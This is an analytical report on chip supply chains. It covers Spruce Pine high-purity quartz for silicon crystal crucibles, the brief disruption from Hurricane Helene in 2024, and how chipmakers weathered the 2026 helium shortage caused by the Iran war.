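Crucible makers melt quartz grains in a spinning mould to form a glass bowl. Momentive Technologies' *Crucible Products* describes crucibles 14 to 36 inches across. A crystal grower fills the crucible with polysilicon and heats it past silicon's melting point of 1,414°C. A machine lowers a small seed crystal until it touches the liquid, then slowly raises it while the seed and the crucible turn in opposite directions. Silicon freezes onto the seed and copies its arrangement of atoms, so the finished cylinder is a single crystal. Most chip wafers are made this way, which is called the Czochralski process.

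Fused quartz suits the job because it withstands the heat and contains only silicon and oxygen. Even so, the liquid silicon slowly dissolves the crucible wall:

Si + SiO₂ → 2 SiO

Most of the silicon monoxide evaporates, and a flow of argon carries it away. Some oxygen stays and enters the crystal, where a small amount helps by strengthening the wafer and trapping metal impurities. Any impurity in the dissolved glass also enters the melt.

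How much of an impurity reaches the crystal depends on its segregation coefficient:

k = concentration in the crystal / concentration in the melt

The value of k is about 0.000008 for iron, so nearly all of it stays in the liquid, but about 0.8 for boron. Wafer makers add boron on purpose to set a wafer's conductivity, sometimes only one atom for every 50 million silicon atoms, so a little extra from the crucible can put the wafer outside its specification. Metals still matter despite their low coefficients, because tiny traces make transistors leak current. Sodium and potassium damage the crucible itself by making the glass crystallise and flake.

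The journalist Ed Conway, whose book *Material World* made Spruce Pine widely known, exaggerated when he said that one atom in the wrong place could derail production (Michigan Public, *A tiny town just got slammed by Helene*, 2024). Every wafer made this way contains hundreds of quadrillions of oxygen atoms per cubic centimetre.

Bubbles in the glass swell in the heat, and when one bursts at the surface, it can release a particle of quartz into the melt. If the particle reaches the growing crystal, it disturbs the rows of atoms, and the fault can spread until the cylinder is no longer a single crystal. Crucible makers therefore give the bowl a clear inner layer with almost no bubbles, but leave bubbles in the outer layer to help spread the heat.

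Each run uses up a crucible. The wall thins and softens over several days. When the furnace cools, the leftover silicon expands as it freezes and cracks the crucible. A grower can sometimes refill a hot crucible and pull several crystals from it, but cannot let it cool and start again. Wafer makers therefore need a steady supply of quartz, even though none of it ends up in the chip as quartz.

### What makes Spruce Pine quartz valuable

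Most quartz contains too much aluminium, iron, sodium or trapped fluid for crucibles. According to Mother Jones, the rocks at Spruce Pine formed about 380 million years ago, when two continents collided and molten minerals cooled deep underground with few impurities. The result was pegmatite, a coarse rock of feldspar, mica and quartz whose large grains separate fairly cleanly when the rock is crushed.

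Processing removes most of the remaining impurities. Plants separate the feldspar and mica from the quartz by flotation, pull out iron-bearing grains with magnets, and wash the surfaces of the quartz grains with acid. The Quartz Corp's *High Purity Quartz* lists the final product as 99.999 percent pure. Quartz from other deposits can reach similar purity with more treatment, so part of Spruce Pine's advantage is lower cost.

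Sibelco, a Belgian company, entered the district in the 1970s by acquiring the American producer Unimin. Sibelco's list of sites shows that it mines and separates minerals at two sites and makes the finished quartz at two others, Crystal and Red Hill. Kay's *The Quartz Corporation closes plant at Altapass* recounts that the French company Imerys and the Norwegian company Norsk Mineral formed The Quartz Corp in 2011 by merging their quartz businesses. The Quartz Corp mines at Spruce Pine but also purifies quartz in Norway, which became important after the storm.

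### The 70 to 90 percent claim

Articles about Spruce Pine often say that it supplies 70 to 90 percent of the world's high-purity quartz, but they differ on what the figure covers. Everstream's *Hurricane disrupts key quartz mines in the U.S*, a supply-chain risk report, applies it to all commercial high-purity quartz without naming who made the estimate. The American Ceramic Society applies it to quartz for crucibles, and Konvoy's *Semiconductor’s Reliance on North Carolina*, an investment newsletter, applies it to quartz for chipmaking. Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal* does name a source, the energy research group BloombergNEF, which estimated that Spruce Pine provides more than 80 percent of commercial supply.

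Neither company publishes its tonnage, so outsiders can't check any of these shares. Everstream puts their combined output at about 20,000 tons a year. According to Carolina Journal, WIRED put world production at 30,000 tons in 2018. Together, these figures would give Spruce Pine a 67 percent share. But the solar industry has grown greatly since 2018, so if the 20,000-ton figure is right, Spruce Pine's share of all high-purity quartz may be lower. Chinese companies supply a lot of quartz for the outer layers of solar crucibles. Spruce Pine's share is probably highest for the inner layer, which touches the silicon.

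The chip industry needed roughly 6,700 tonnes of this quartz for crucibles in 2024, about a third of the output reported for Spruce Pine. This estimate assumes that a 60-kilogram crucible yields 1,000 wafers of 300 millimetres, or 60 grams of quartz per wafer. World wafer shipments that year were about 12 billion square inches, equivalent to some 112 million wafers of that size. The estimate excludes quartz parts for chipmaking machines.

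Most of the rest goes to solar panel makers, who grow silicon crystals in much the same way but accept more impurities. Konvoy reports that China used 63 percent of the world's high-purity silica sand in 2024, nearly all of it for solar. On an earnings call in February 2025, Imerys' managers described solar as The Quartz Corp's main market and chips as a smaller, steadier one (Imerys, *Q4 FY2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). In a shortage, chip wafer makers could outbid solar companies for much of this quartz, although some solar grades would not be pure enough for chips.

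In March 2024 Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in a widely shared post that the modern economry rests on a single road in Spruce Pine. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, then examined whether all chipmaking depends on the site. He accepted that Spruce Pine is the dominant source of crucible quartz, but argued that manufacturers could switch to synthetic quartz and other deposits at a higher cost. Losing the mines would therefore disrupt chipmaking but not end it.

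Conway's position is closer to Potter's than to Mollick's. He has described Spruce Pine's advantage as a rare combination of purity, availability and price, and acknowledged that Russia, Brazil and China also produce high-purity quartz. He and Potter differ mainly over how long it would take to replace Spruce Pine's supply. Conway wrote after the storm that it would take months and possibly years (reported in Fortune, 2024).

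### Fourteen days in 2024

Both companies stopped work on Thursday 26 September 2024, before the worst of the storm arrived. The Quartz Corp (2024) described its shutdown as preparation for the hurricane. Helene and an earlier storm dropped about 24 inches (61 centimetres) of rain on Spruce Pine. The North Toe River flooded the lower part of the town about 10 feet deep and cut off power, water and phone service.

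On 30 September satellite images showed flooding at one of the quartz sites. The next day Sibelco declared force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control prevented it from meeting its contracts. On 2 October The Quartz Corp completed its first visual inspections and found damage mostly in ancillary units, which support production but don't mine or process quartz.

Horwitz, who visited that afternoon, gives a gloomier account in *WE’VE GOT A LOT OF PEOPLE KILLED HERE*. The article describes idle quarries, a flooded Sibelco office and a railway washed into the river near The Quartz Corp's plant. Workers could not reach the lower part of that plant. A Sibelco employee said nobody would know the full damage to the refineries until the power came back. The publisher's investment fund held shares in companies that might benefit from a quartz shortage, but the article also quotes Sibelco's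 director of operations, who said the mine's condition was "not as dire as you might read online".

Two days later Sibelco reported only minor damage to its operating facilities and none to its stock of finished quartz. Its main obstacle was the lack of electricity, according to Sibelco's *Progress with Spruce Pine Recovery Activities*. More than 100 power lines were down, and town officials thought full restoration might take up to three weeks. Everstream reports that a shortage of transformers was delaying substation repairs, which in turn held up the supply of quartz.

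On 10 October, 14 days after the shutdown, Sibelco announced that it had restarted production and shipments and was gradually returning to full capacity. The Quartz Corp also restarted in stages and expected to return to normal within weeks. Its equipment had largely survived, but up to a quarter of its workforce was helping with the local recovery.

The railway mattered less than early reports suggested. Michigan Public called it the main shipping route for the quartz, but Everstream reported that both companies relied mainly on trucks. The rail operator, CSX, expected a long closure, yet Sibelco was shipping again within two weeks. Trucks could handle the volume because an output of 20,000 tons a year is about 55 tons a day, which three large trucks can carry.

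### Why chipmakers did not run short

If both companies had lost two weeks of production, they would have produced about 770 fewer tons of quartz, or 4 percent of Spruce Pine's annual output. The real loss was larger because neither company returned to full production immediately, but stocks along the supply chain could easily cover it. The Quartz Corp (2024) had unprocessed quartz in Norway and finished quartz in storage, and had paid more attention to such reserves since the pandemic. Crucible makers and wafer makers also had their own supplies. Everstream expected these stocks to prevent a significant chip shortage for one to two months, and expected strain to begin after about three.

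Some chip suppliers also told the electronics manufacturer Jabil that they expected no effect, citing inventories and other sources (Jabil's *Sibelco Restarts Production and Customer Shipments at Spruce Pine Following Hurricane Helene*). Solar companies had seemed more vulnerable. The solar analyst Johannes Bernreuter told NPR that a stoppage of more than a few weeks would seriously affect their silicon production.

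The outcome matched the calmer forecasts. Within days of the storm, G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, predicted in *Hurricane Helene and the Great Quartz Shortage Threat* that it would not materially affect the 2024 chip market. When the first shipments left, Hutcheson judged the effect on chip markets "virtually non-existent" in *Chip Wars*. That judgment came too early to be conclusive, since existing stocks would have hidden a shortage for another month or more.

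Later figures are better evidence. SEMI recorded wafer shipments of about 3.2 billion square inches in each of the third and fourth quarters of 2024. Shipments in the first quarter of 2025 were about 2 percent higher than a year earlier. Imerys' managers said in February that The Quartz Corp's chip business had held up well throughout 2024.

The timing of the storm was lucky. Sibelco dates a sharp downturn in solar demand to mid-2024, a few months earlier, and solar companies already had large stocks of quartz. The same two-week disruption would have hurt Chinese crucible makers much more in 2023, when they were short of inner-layer quartz and paid very high prices for it.

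The solar downturn has since done more lasting damage to Spruce Pine's quartz industry than the flood. The Quartz Corp's *Restructuring U.S* announced the indefinite closure of its Altapass plant and the loss of 20 to 30 jobs. Sibelco still reported difficult conditions for solar quartz in the first half of 2026. With fewer plants running, the district may have less spare capacity to recover from another disruption.

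### Synthetic silica and other deposits

Nobody needed substitutes for mined quartz after Helene, so the disruption did not test them. The most developed is synthetic silica, which manufacturers make by burning or reacting purified silicon compounds. It can be purer than mined quartz, and the industry already uses it for photomasks and optical fibre. Momentive Technologies' *Quartz Crucibles* lists crucibles with a synthetic inner surface for sale alongside those made from natural sand. These crucibles still need natural quartz for their outer layers, but it can be less pure because it does not touch the silicon.

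Synthetic silica costs more than natural quartz, but the difference would be small for a chip company. If it cost $50,000 more per tonne, making an entire 60-kilogram crucible from it would add $3,000, or $3 for each of 1,000 wafers. A blank 300-millimetre wafer costs roughly $100, and a finished wafer of advanced AI processors costs well over $10,000. A solar company would find the premium much harder to afford because its wafers sell for very little.

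Replacing all the natural quartz in chip crucibles with synthetic quartz would be difficult because it would take thousands of tonnes a year, and most existing synthetic capacity serves other customers. New plants would take time to build, and wafer makers would have to pull trial crystals before trusting a new crucible. TechInsights judged in *Hurricane Helene Disrupts Access to the World’s most Critical Quartz Mine* that synthetic quartz and deposits in Africa, Brazil and Russia fell short in either purity or scale. According to emorphy's *Two mines in North Carolina are the world's only producer*, Mollick guessed that losing Spruce Pine would cause a few years of disruption while alternatives expanded.

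These estimates probably describe full replacement at normal prices. The users who value purity most would switch to synthetic silica first, and each tonne used in chip crucibles would free natural quartz for other users. Chip wafer makers could therefore recover well before the solar industry. A six-month outage could still cause serious shortages, because Everstream expected stocks to run out sooner than that and building much new capacity would take longer.

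### China's search for its own quartz

China has the strongest reason to find another source, because its solar industry uses so much imported quartz. In February 2024, Inner Mongolia Ojing, a Chinese crucible maker, agreed to buy $350 million of quartz from Sibelco.

Chinese geologists have since announced several finds. According to Kay, one report put reserves in Henan province and the Altay region of Xinjiang at more than 35 million tons. *Tibet quartz discovery boosts China's self-sufficiency push for hi-tech materials* (Bela, 2026) describes another find, in Tibet in June 2026. Crucible makers need a plant that can purify quartz to the same standard in every batch, so it means little that 35 million tons in the ground equals 1,750 years of Spruce Pine's reported output.

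Progress on that standard has been uneven. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese quartz approved for semiconductor equipment and DRAM manufacturing* reports that chipmakers have approved Chinese quartz for parts of chipmaking equipment and for making DRAM memory chips, but that Spruce Pine still dominates the supply of quartz for crucibles. It makes sense to qualify a new material in this order, since parts around the wafer have less contact with it than a crucible has with molten silicon.

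In September 2026 the Chinese materials company Grandit announced that a joint venture would spend 1.1 billion yuan ($164 million) on high-purity quartz for chipmaking, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Grandit Jumps on USD164 Million Plan to Boost Domestic High-Purity Quartz*. The plan appears to involve technology from Heraeus Conamic UK, a quartz glass maker. If so, China may gain some of the necessary processing knowledge through an acquisition instead of developing it independently.

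### The case for quartz as American leverage

Berkeley Research Group, an American consulting firm, argues in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026) that China's control of rare earths is serious but limited. Making advanced chips requires many layers of materials, machines, software and skill, and China still depends on the United States and its allies for several of them, including quartz. Quartz is valuable in a dispute because a wafer maker would need time to replace a material it has already qualified.

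BRG's argument is more cautious than the subtitle's phrase "hidden geography of semiconductor leverage" suggests. BRG says that quartz does not offset the leverage provided by rare earths, which matter to many more industries, and that no government has a single means of controlling it. The political commentator Peter Zeihan likewise says in Zeihan on Geopolitics that the mines give the United States only some leverage.

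European companies own the mines, but the mines are in North Carolina, so the US government can still require an export licence for the quartz. Its control weakens further along the supply chain. Licensing rules could still apply to American quartz sent to Norway for purification, but a crucible made from it in Japan might be exempt because it falls below the usual 25 percent threshold for American content. Some quartz is also already abroad.

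The United States would find it harder to choose a target for a quartz ban. Everstream names Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan and GlobalWafers of Taiwan as likely major users of Spruce Pine quartz. A general ban would hit these companies first, and through them the fabs that make American AI chips. The United States could refuse licences only for China, but Chinese fabs could then buy finished wafers from Japan or Taiwan. To stop that, allied governments would have to restrict wafers as well, and a wafer ban would not require a quartz ban.

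China's own wafer makers could also outlast a cut-off by drawing on the solar industry's stocks of quartz sand, which, unlike photoresist, does not spoil. The size of those stocks is uncertain. In February 2025 an investment analyst told Imerys' managers that their outlook implied China held a year and a half's worth, which he thought unrealistic. Imerys' chief executive, Alessandro Dazza, replied that he had no idea whether the stocks were that large. Even a stock equal to six months of total national use would supply chip crucibles for ten years, if they took 5 percent of China's quartz and the stored quartz was pure enough.

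A cut-off would therefore mainly hurt Chinese solar manufacturers. China might make a concession to protect such an important industry, but hurting it would do little to slow Chinese AI. The solar glut has also weakened the threat, since manufacturers with too many panels and large stocks can wait out a cut-off.

A ban would hurt the sellers sooner. Sibelco reported that US–China tariff talks hurt its quartz sales in 2025, even though neither government had banned the trade. The industry has already closed a plant, and a ban would take away its largest market. Most of the lost jobs would be in a small town still recovering from a flood. The US government could easily bear these losses, but China could respond by restricting rare earths again.

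BRG's own account of Chinese export controls gives another reason not to use quartz this way. BRG observes that the target learns from each restriction what to stockpile and replace. An American quartz ban would likewise encourage China to develop synthetic silica and domestic mines, which already have government attention and investors. BRG recommends using such knowledge to build resilience and warns against reckless retaliation. It advises companies to trace their dependence on quartz beyond their direct suppliers. It also suggests that governments watch for Chinese quartz exploration, perhaps hidden within gold projects, though it acknowledges that no public evidence shows this happening.

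The United States has leverage over China as long as China lacks qualified crucible quartz, but that leverage is more useful in a trade dispute than in an attempt to govern AI. Washington could plausibly trade quartz licences for rare-earth licences. Limiting its AI development would be a far larger concession for China, and the loss of quartz would take months to affect the supply of AI chips.

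## The helium shortage of 2026

In March 2026, Iran's war with the United States and Israel cut off Qatar's helium, about 30 percent of world supply, and most of that supply was still unavailable in November. The disruption has lasted much longer than the one at Spruce Pine, where Hurricane Helene stopped quartz production for two weeks and stocks made up for the lost output. No large chipmaker is known to have stopped production because of the helium shortage, but some university laboratories had to shut down instruments.

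### What helium does in a fab

Much of chipmaking takes place in vacuum chambers, where wafers are hard to cool. During etching, electrically charged gas bombards the wafer and heats it. The wafer touches its support at only scattered points, and a vacuum carries away almost no heat, so fabs blow helium into the narrow gap behind the wafer. Helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and doesn't react with anything in the chamber. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, explains in Chan's *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (2026) that the helium keeps the temperature constant across the wafer. Hot spots would etch at a different speed, so transistors meant to be identical would differ in size.

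TrendForce lists several other uses for helium in a fab. Fabs purge pipes and chambers with it to remove air and leftover gases, and use it to carry reactive vapours into the machines that deposit thin films. To find a leak, a technician sprays helium around the outside of a vacuum chamber while a detector samples the gas inside. Helium atoms slip through tiny holes, and ordinary air contains so little helium that even a trace in the chamber indicates a leak.

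Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, says 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a fab use helium, in hundreds of steps, according to Cailian Press's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026). He says the whole fab would have to stop without it.

Other inert gases can't replace helium. At the average Korean import price for 2023, a cubic metre of neon cost about $150, compared with $21 to $42 for helium at the spot prices of October 2026. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports a far higher estimate from Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State University, who said that neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium. His figure is far too high. The bigger obstacle is quantity, because the world probably makes less than 1 million cubic metres of neon a year, and figures from the credit-rating agency Moody's imply that chipmakers use about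 42 million cubic metres of helium a year.

### Why helium is hard to produce and store

Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay, and over millions of years some of it collects in the same rocks that trap natural gas. Qatar's natural gas contains very little helium, but the country's liquefied natural gas (LNG) plants process enormous volumes of gas. They cool it to about −162°C, which turns the methane liquid but leaves the helium in the remaining gas. Another plant purifies helium from that gas, so helium production stops if LNG production does.

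Exporters ship helium as a liquid because it takes up about one seven-hundredth of the space it does as a gas. The liquid has to stay at −269°C, about four degrees above absolute zero. Heat slowly leaks into even the best container and boils some of the liquid, and the pressure rises until a valve lets gas escape. Chan reports that containers can hold their helium for 35 to 48 days before the valve opens. Electricity and Control (2026), a trade magazine, puts the loss from storage containers at about 1 percent a day. At that rate, a late delivery that arrived after 45 days would still contain about 64 percent of its helium.

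Helium does not spoil, and a company can let liquid helium warm up and keep it indefinitely as compressed gas. The largest stores are underground salt caverns. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *The AI economy runs on helium* that liquid helium begins to "degrade" after about 45 days, but this limit matters mainly for shipments and for fabs that store liquid. Richard Brook, a helium consultant, estimates that chipmakers can store about six weeks' worth, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.

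The containers are scarce too. Each one costs about $1 million, and Nguyen reports that a new one can take up to 18 months to build.

### How the war cut off Qatar's helium

The war began on 28 February 2026. Iranian drones attacked Ras Laffan, the industrial complex north of Doha where Qatar produces its helium. The state-owned operator halted production on 2 March and declared force majeure two days later. Iran struck the complex again on 18 and 19 March, and the operator said the new damage would cut annual helium exports by 14 percent and take years to repair.

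Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The closure did more immediate harm than the lasting damage to the plants, because it trapped helium that Qatar could otherwise have sold. Chan reports that it also stranded about 200 containers. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, expected the first months to be the worst, while suppliers found other sources and moved containers to them. Asian buyers continued to receive helium already at sea for a few weeks before deliveries stopped.

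Nguyen says that around 80 percent of the world's helium passes through the strait, which can't be right because the United States alone produces more than 40 percent. The US Geological Survey estimates that Qatar produced about 63 million cubic metres in 2025, a third of the world total. Other estimates put its share at 30 percent.

The shortage was smaller than Qatar's share suggests because world supply had exceeded demand. Lichtenberg cites Moody's figures of 184 million cubic metres of supply in 2025 and 170 million of demand. Removing 30 to 33 percent of that supply leaves about 123 to 129 million, which is 24 to 28 percent less than demand but still about three times what chipmakers use. If chipmakers could get first claim on the remaining helium, other users would absorb the whole shortage.

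The lasting damage is less important than the closed strait. On the same figures, losing 14 percent of Qatar's output would remove about 9 million cubic metres a year, less than the 2025 surplus of 14 million.

Asian chipmakers depended on Qatari helium much more than the world did on average. South Korea got 64.7 percent of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025, according to the Korea International Trade Association. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan got nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar, up from 46 percent four years earlier.

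TrendForce cites a much lower figure for Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium, about 30 percent. The customs figure is more convincing. It also covers other rare gases, but Qatar sells helium rather than neon or xenon, so its share of Taiwan's helium imports was probably at least as high. The lower figure may cover one company's contracts or count recycled gas as a domestic source. With either figure, independence from Qatar can't explain Taiwan's record in 2026.

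### Prices and government responses

Spot prices had doubled by 21 March. But spot sales normally make up only about 2 percent of the market, and most buyers have long-term contracts, so their prices rose later. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30 percent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

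Brook told Cailian Press that the spot price had tripled by October. Cailian Press put trades at $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet (28 cubic metres), which is consistent with a tripling if the price before the war was no more than about $400. Earlier in the year, experts cited in IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* had said that prices might exceed $2,000 if the disruption lasted 60 to 90 days. By October it had lasted more than seven months, and prices had not risen that high.

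Russia imposed temporary export controls in April to protect its domestic supply, as St. John (2026) reports in *U.S. says helium is now a critical material*. American and European sanctions already barred Russian helium, so the controls mattered most to China, which bought about 40 percent of its imported helium from Russia in 2025. Russia's Amur complex could in principle supply a quarter of world demand, but delays, explosions and sanctions have kept it well below capacity.

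China was badly placed because it imports more than 85 percent of its helium and had no state helium reserve, though it had one for crude oil. It moved to create a helium reserve in June and temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the supply risk to ease quickly. The ban looks much more like hoarding than an attempt to put pressure on other countries, since China has little helium to withhold.

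Buyers in Asia turned to the United States, which by July had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). American helium exports have risen 70 percent since the war began, Cailian Press reports, citing the Wyoming Energy Authority.

The US Congress ordered the privatisation of the federal helium system in 2013, and the Bureau of Land Management completed its sale to the industrial gas company Messer in 2024. The sale left the government with no reserve to release in an emergency or set aside for hospitals and universities, though it did not reduce the amount of helium in the world.

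On 23 October the Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers and increases government monitoring. The US Geological Survey had put helium on a similar list in 2018 but later dropped it because domestic supply seemed secure. The new listing will not produce much helium soon. Blue Spruce Operating plans a new plant in Wyoming, and start-ups are exploring elsewhere, but Kornbluth says in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that their biggest problem is raising money before they have any revenue.

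### The spring forecasts and the outcome

The most alarming forecasts came in March and April. Tom's Hardware wrote that fabs were "weeks away from feeling it". The Stack's *China's chipmakers are reportedly in triage mode* reported that some companies were deciding which lines to halt and might run low on helium by the end of April. In *Beyond export controls*, the consulting firm Trivium China wrote that smaller Chinese fabs could run out within weeks because they held little stock and few had invested in recycling.

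Others were much calmer. The newsletter *Data to start your week helium special* (2026) forecast no significant threat to the AI economy even if Qatar took years to recover. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, predicted little effect on chip sales because nine earlier supply disasters had caused no collapse, including one that removed half the world's capacity to make a packaging material. On average, chip sales in the year after these disasters were slightly above their five-year trend.

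That comparison is weaker than it looks because an average of nine events can hide one bad one, and worldwide sales are a poor measure of how small fabs fared. Hutcheson also accepts that the monthly differences could be noise. But his forecast was right. Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (2026) reports no measurable effect on chip sales or production after ten weeks.

In June, Petroni and Orru reported in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that the feared shortage had not reached the industry. TSMC expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported none. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruption at the end of July.

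In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemistry professor at Washington University in St Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plants closing. This is weak evidence by itself, because Hayes uses helium for research and does not study chip companies. But a large closure would have been hard to hide when customers were competing for every accelerator.

The shortage had some effect on the industry. Polar Semiconductor, which has a fab in Minnesota, says one of its three helium suppliers restricted its allocations. Much less is known about the small Chinese fabs that worried Trivium China, and The Stack described information about helium stocks as mostly rumour.

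### Why chipmakers kept running

Helium stocks covered the first months of the shortage. Reuters reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had enough to last until at least June, and the Taiwanese press put TSMC's stock at more than two months. These figures exceed Brook's estimate of six weeks. SupplyChainBrain's *War Shortage of Helium Looms for Hi-Tech Manufacturers, Others* offers a likely explanation, which is that the figures include helium the companies had under contract but not yet in their tanks. That would count some deliveries as stock in the days-of-cover formula. It also means that the Korean companies' cover depended on whether their suppliers could find helium outside Qatar.

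Those suppliers had large underground stores. In July 2025, Linde opened a cavern in Beaumont, Texas, that can hold more than 85 million cubic metres, about half the world's annual demand. Air Products told Petroni and Orru that its own store in Beaumont had helped it serve customers after Qatari deliveries fell. Air Liquide has a cavern in Germany that can hold about 47 million cubic metres.

But the caverns were not necessarily full when the war began. Linde's had been open for only eight months, and the world's surplus in 2025 was 14 million cubic metres, enough to cover the loss of Qatar's supply for about four months. The caverns may have contained much more than that from earlier years, but the companies don't publish how much helium they store.

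Recycling helped some fabs a lot. Hutcheson says TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. If so, two months of stock would last 10 to 20 months without deliveries. Samsung had also installed a recycling system before the war. But almost no helium can be recovered from some uses, such as leak detection, where it escapes into the air. Fabs that recycle little also kept running, so recycling can't explain why the industry as a whole did.

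Long-term contracts entitled chipmakers to helium, but a supplier with none can suspend a contract. Air Liquide's American subsidiary Airgas declared force majeure in March. Linde also declared it on supplies to a biomedical imaging centre in Boston, which could get no liquid helium from the company. Yet in June, Linde said it was largely insulated from the disruption. A company with several sources still had helium to sell and had to choose which customers to supply.

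Kornbluth says that in a shortage, suppliers allocate helium by importance, with chipmaking and medical imaging first. Chipmakers can also pay more than almost any other buyer. "They'll outbid anybody", Brook said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Air Liquide opens Taiwan factory as helium shortage tightens around chip makers*. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, a supply chain specialist at Moody's, says this ability to pay is the main reason for the chip industry's resilience. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) likewise argued in April that chipmakers could easily outbid other industries.

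The best explanation for why production continued after June is that nearly all large chipmakers had priority with suppliers and enough money to use it. Their stocks and recycling varied, and the Korean chipmakers had depended heavily on Qatar. Suppliers rarely had to choose between fabs and hospitals because there was enough helium outside Qatar for both, although Trivium China had warned that hospitals and armed forces might come before fabs.

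### What helium adds to the cost of a wafer

Nguyen values an advanced wafer at about $15,000, and making one takes roughly $10 of helium. The table shows the effect of higher helium prices if the fab uses the same amount.

| Helium price | Helium per wafer | Share of a $15,000 wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | $10 | 0.07 percent |
| Tripled | $30 | 0.2 percent |
| Five times as high | $50 | 0.3 percent |
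| Fifteen times as high | $150 | 1 percent |

Nguyen doesn't give a source for the $10, but it is plausible. If chipmakers use 42 million cubic metres of helium a year and global wafer shipments are equivalent to about 112 million 300-millimetre wafers, an average wafer takes about 0.38 cubic metres. At $400 per thousand cubic feet, that costs a little over $5. Advanced wafers go through many more steps than average, so they probably use more.

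*Data to start your week* gives a higher estimate, putting helium at 0.5 to 1 percent of a fab's costs, or 1.5 to 3 percent if the price triples. That could be right for simple, older chips, since $5 of helium is 0.5 to 1 percent of the cost of a wafer that takes $500 to $1,000 to process. A price increase therefore affects makers of cheap chips most. GlobalFoundries, which makes older types of chip, expected its efforts to secure supplies to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point per quarter in 2026.

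Tripling helium's pre-war price would add about $1.2 billion a year to the whole industry's costs. That is little compared with the roughly $650 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together planned to spend on American AI infrastructure in 2026. As with other cheap inputs, losing the supply altogether is a greater danger than paying more for it.

### Who went short instead

Researchers, who account for about 10 percent of world helium use, had little chance of outbidding a chip fab. They use helium mainly to cool the superconducting magnets in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) machines, which reveal the structure of molecules. In Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026), Hayes reported hearing that some suppliers had cut researchers' allotments in half.

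The shortage's effects on a laboratory depended on its equipment and supplier. Yohei Miyanoiri of the University of Osaka said that Japanese facilities without machines to recover and reliquefy helium increasingly had to shut down instruments, and that research was moving to shared centres like his. The Boston centre that lost its Linde deliveries expected to shut down a magnet for imaging rodents unless it found another source. The University of Connecticut needed about 2,000 litres of helium to cool a second-hand NMR machine and found a new supplier at twice the price.

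Messer raised the price it charged Northwestern University by about 14 percent early in the war, to more than $31.70 a litre, or about $1,200 per thousand cubic feet of gas, the top of the spot range in October. Laboratories were paying far more than large gas buyers even before the shortage, because they buy small amounts of liquid, which cost more to deliver.

Many other researchers told Physics Today in April that they were not yet having trouble. Earlier shortages had persuaded universities to install recycling equipment or buy magnets that need no liquid helium. Kornbluth put balloon sellers in the same low-priority group as researchers, and the newsletter predicted that suppliers would first cut deliveries for balloons and welding, which together make up a quarter of American demand. Hospitals, like chipmakers, had priority.

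Even if chipmakers had run short of helium, AI chips might not have been the first products affected. Bloomberg Economics' Michael Deng noted that chipmakers could keep making AI chips and cut back on less profitable consumer products.

### The shortage at the end of 2026

The shortage has not ended. In June Qatar was preparing to resume LNG shipments while American and Iranian officials negotiated a peace agreement, but in October the strait was still largely closed. Cailian Press reports that helium production and some shipping restarted in the second half of the year, at volumes far below those before the war. Accounts from early November, the most recent before December, still describe Qatar's supply as cut off. Fabs are running, but helium is expensive and buyers are waiting for the strait to open.

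Kornbluth said in October that the shortage would probably end almost immediately if that happened. In April he had expected recovery to take months after a reopening. By October the remaining shortfall was smaller because other supplies had come in and Qatar had partly restarted production.

Some observers say the crisis is getting worse. In October the American television programme 60 Minutes reported that many industries were feeling the shortage. The accompanying CBS News article, *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026), says in its title that the supply chain "is in crisis". Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had called helium an overlooked bottleneck in June, according to Zafar's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (2026). S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* warned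 that a temporary logistics problem could become a lasting shortage if the disruption continued into the second half of 2026, which it did.

Their strongest evidence is that suppliers are using up their stored helium. If Qatar had exported nothing and demand had stayed the same, the world would have used about 31 to 35 million cubic metres more helium than it produced between March and early December. Qatar's partial restart reduced that shortfall, and higher prices and cuts to other users must have reduced it too. The storage caverns could hold several times as much, but nobody outside the companies knows how full they were or how much is left.

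If the caverns ran out, chipmakers would still have first claim on current production, which is about three times what they need. That margin will shrink as they use more. Nguyen cites a forecast by the research firm IDTechEx that chipmakers' helium use could increase fivefold by 2035. Five times 42 million cubic metres is more than the world produces now. Chipmakers can outbid other buyers for the helium they need while they use a quarter of the supply, but this would no longer protect them from a shortage if they needed nearly all of it.

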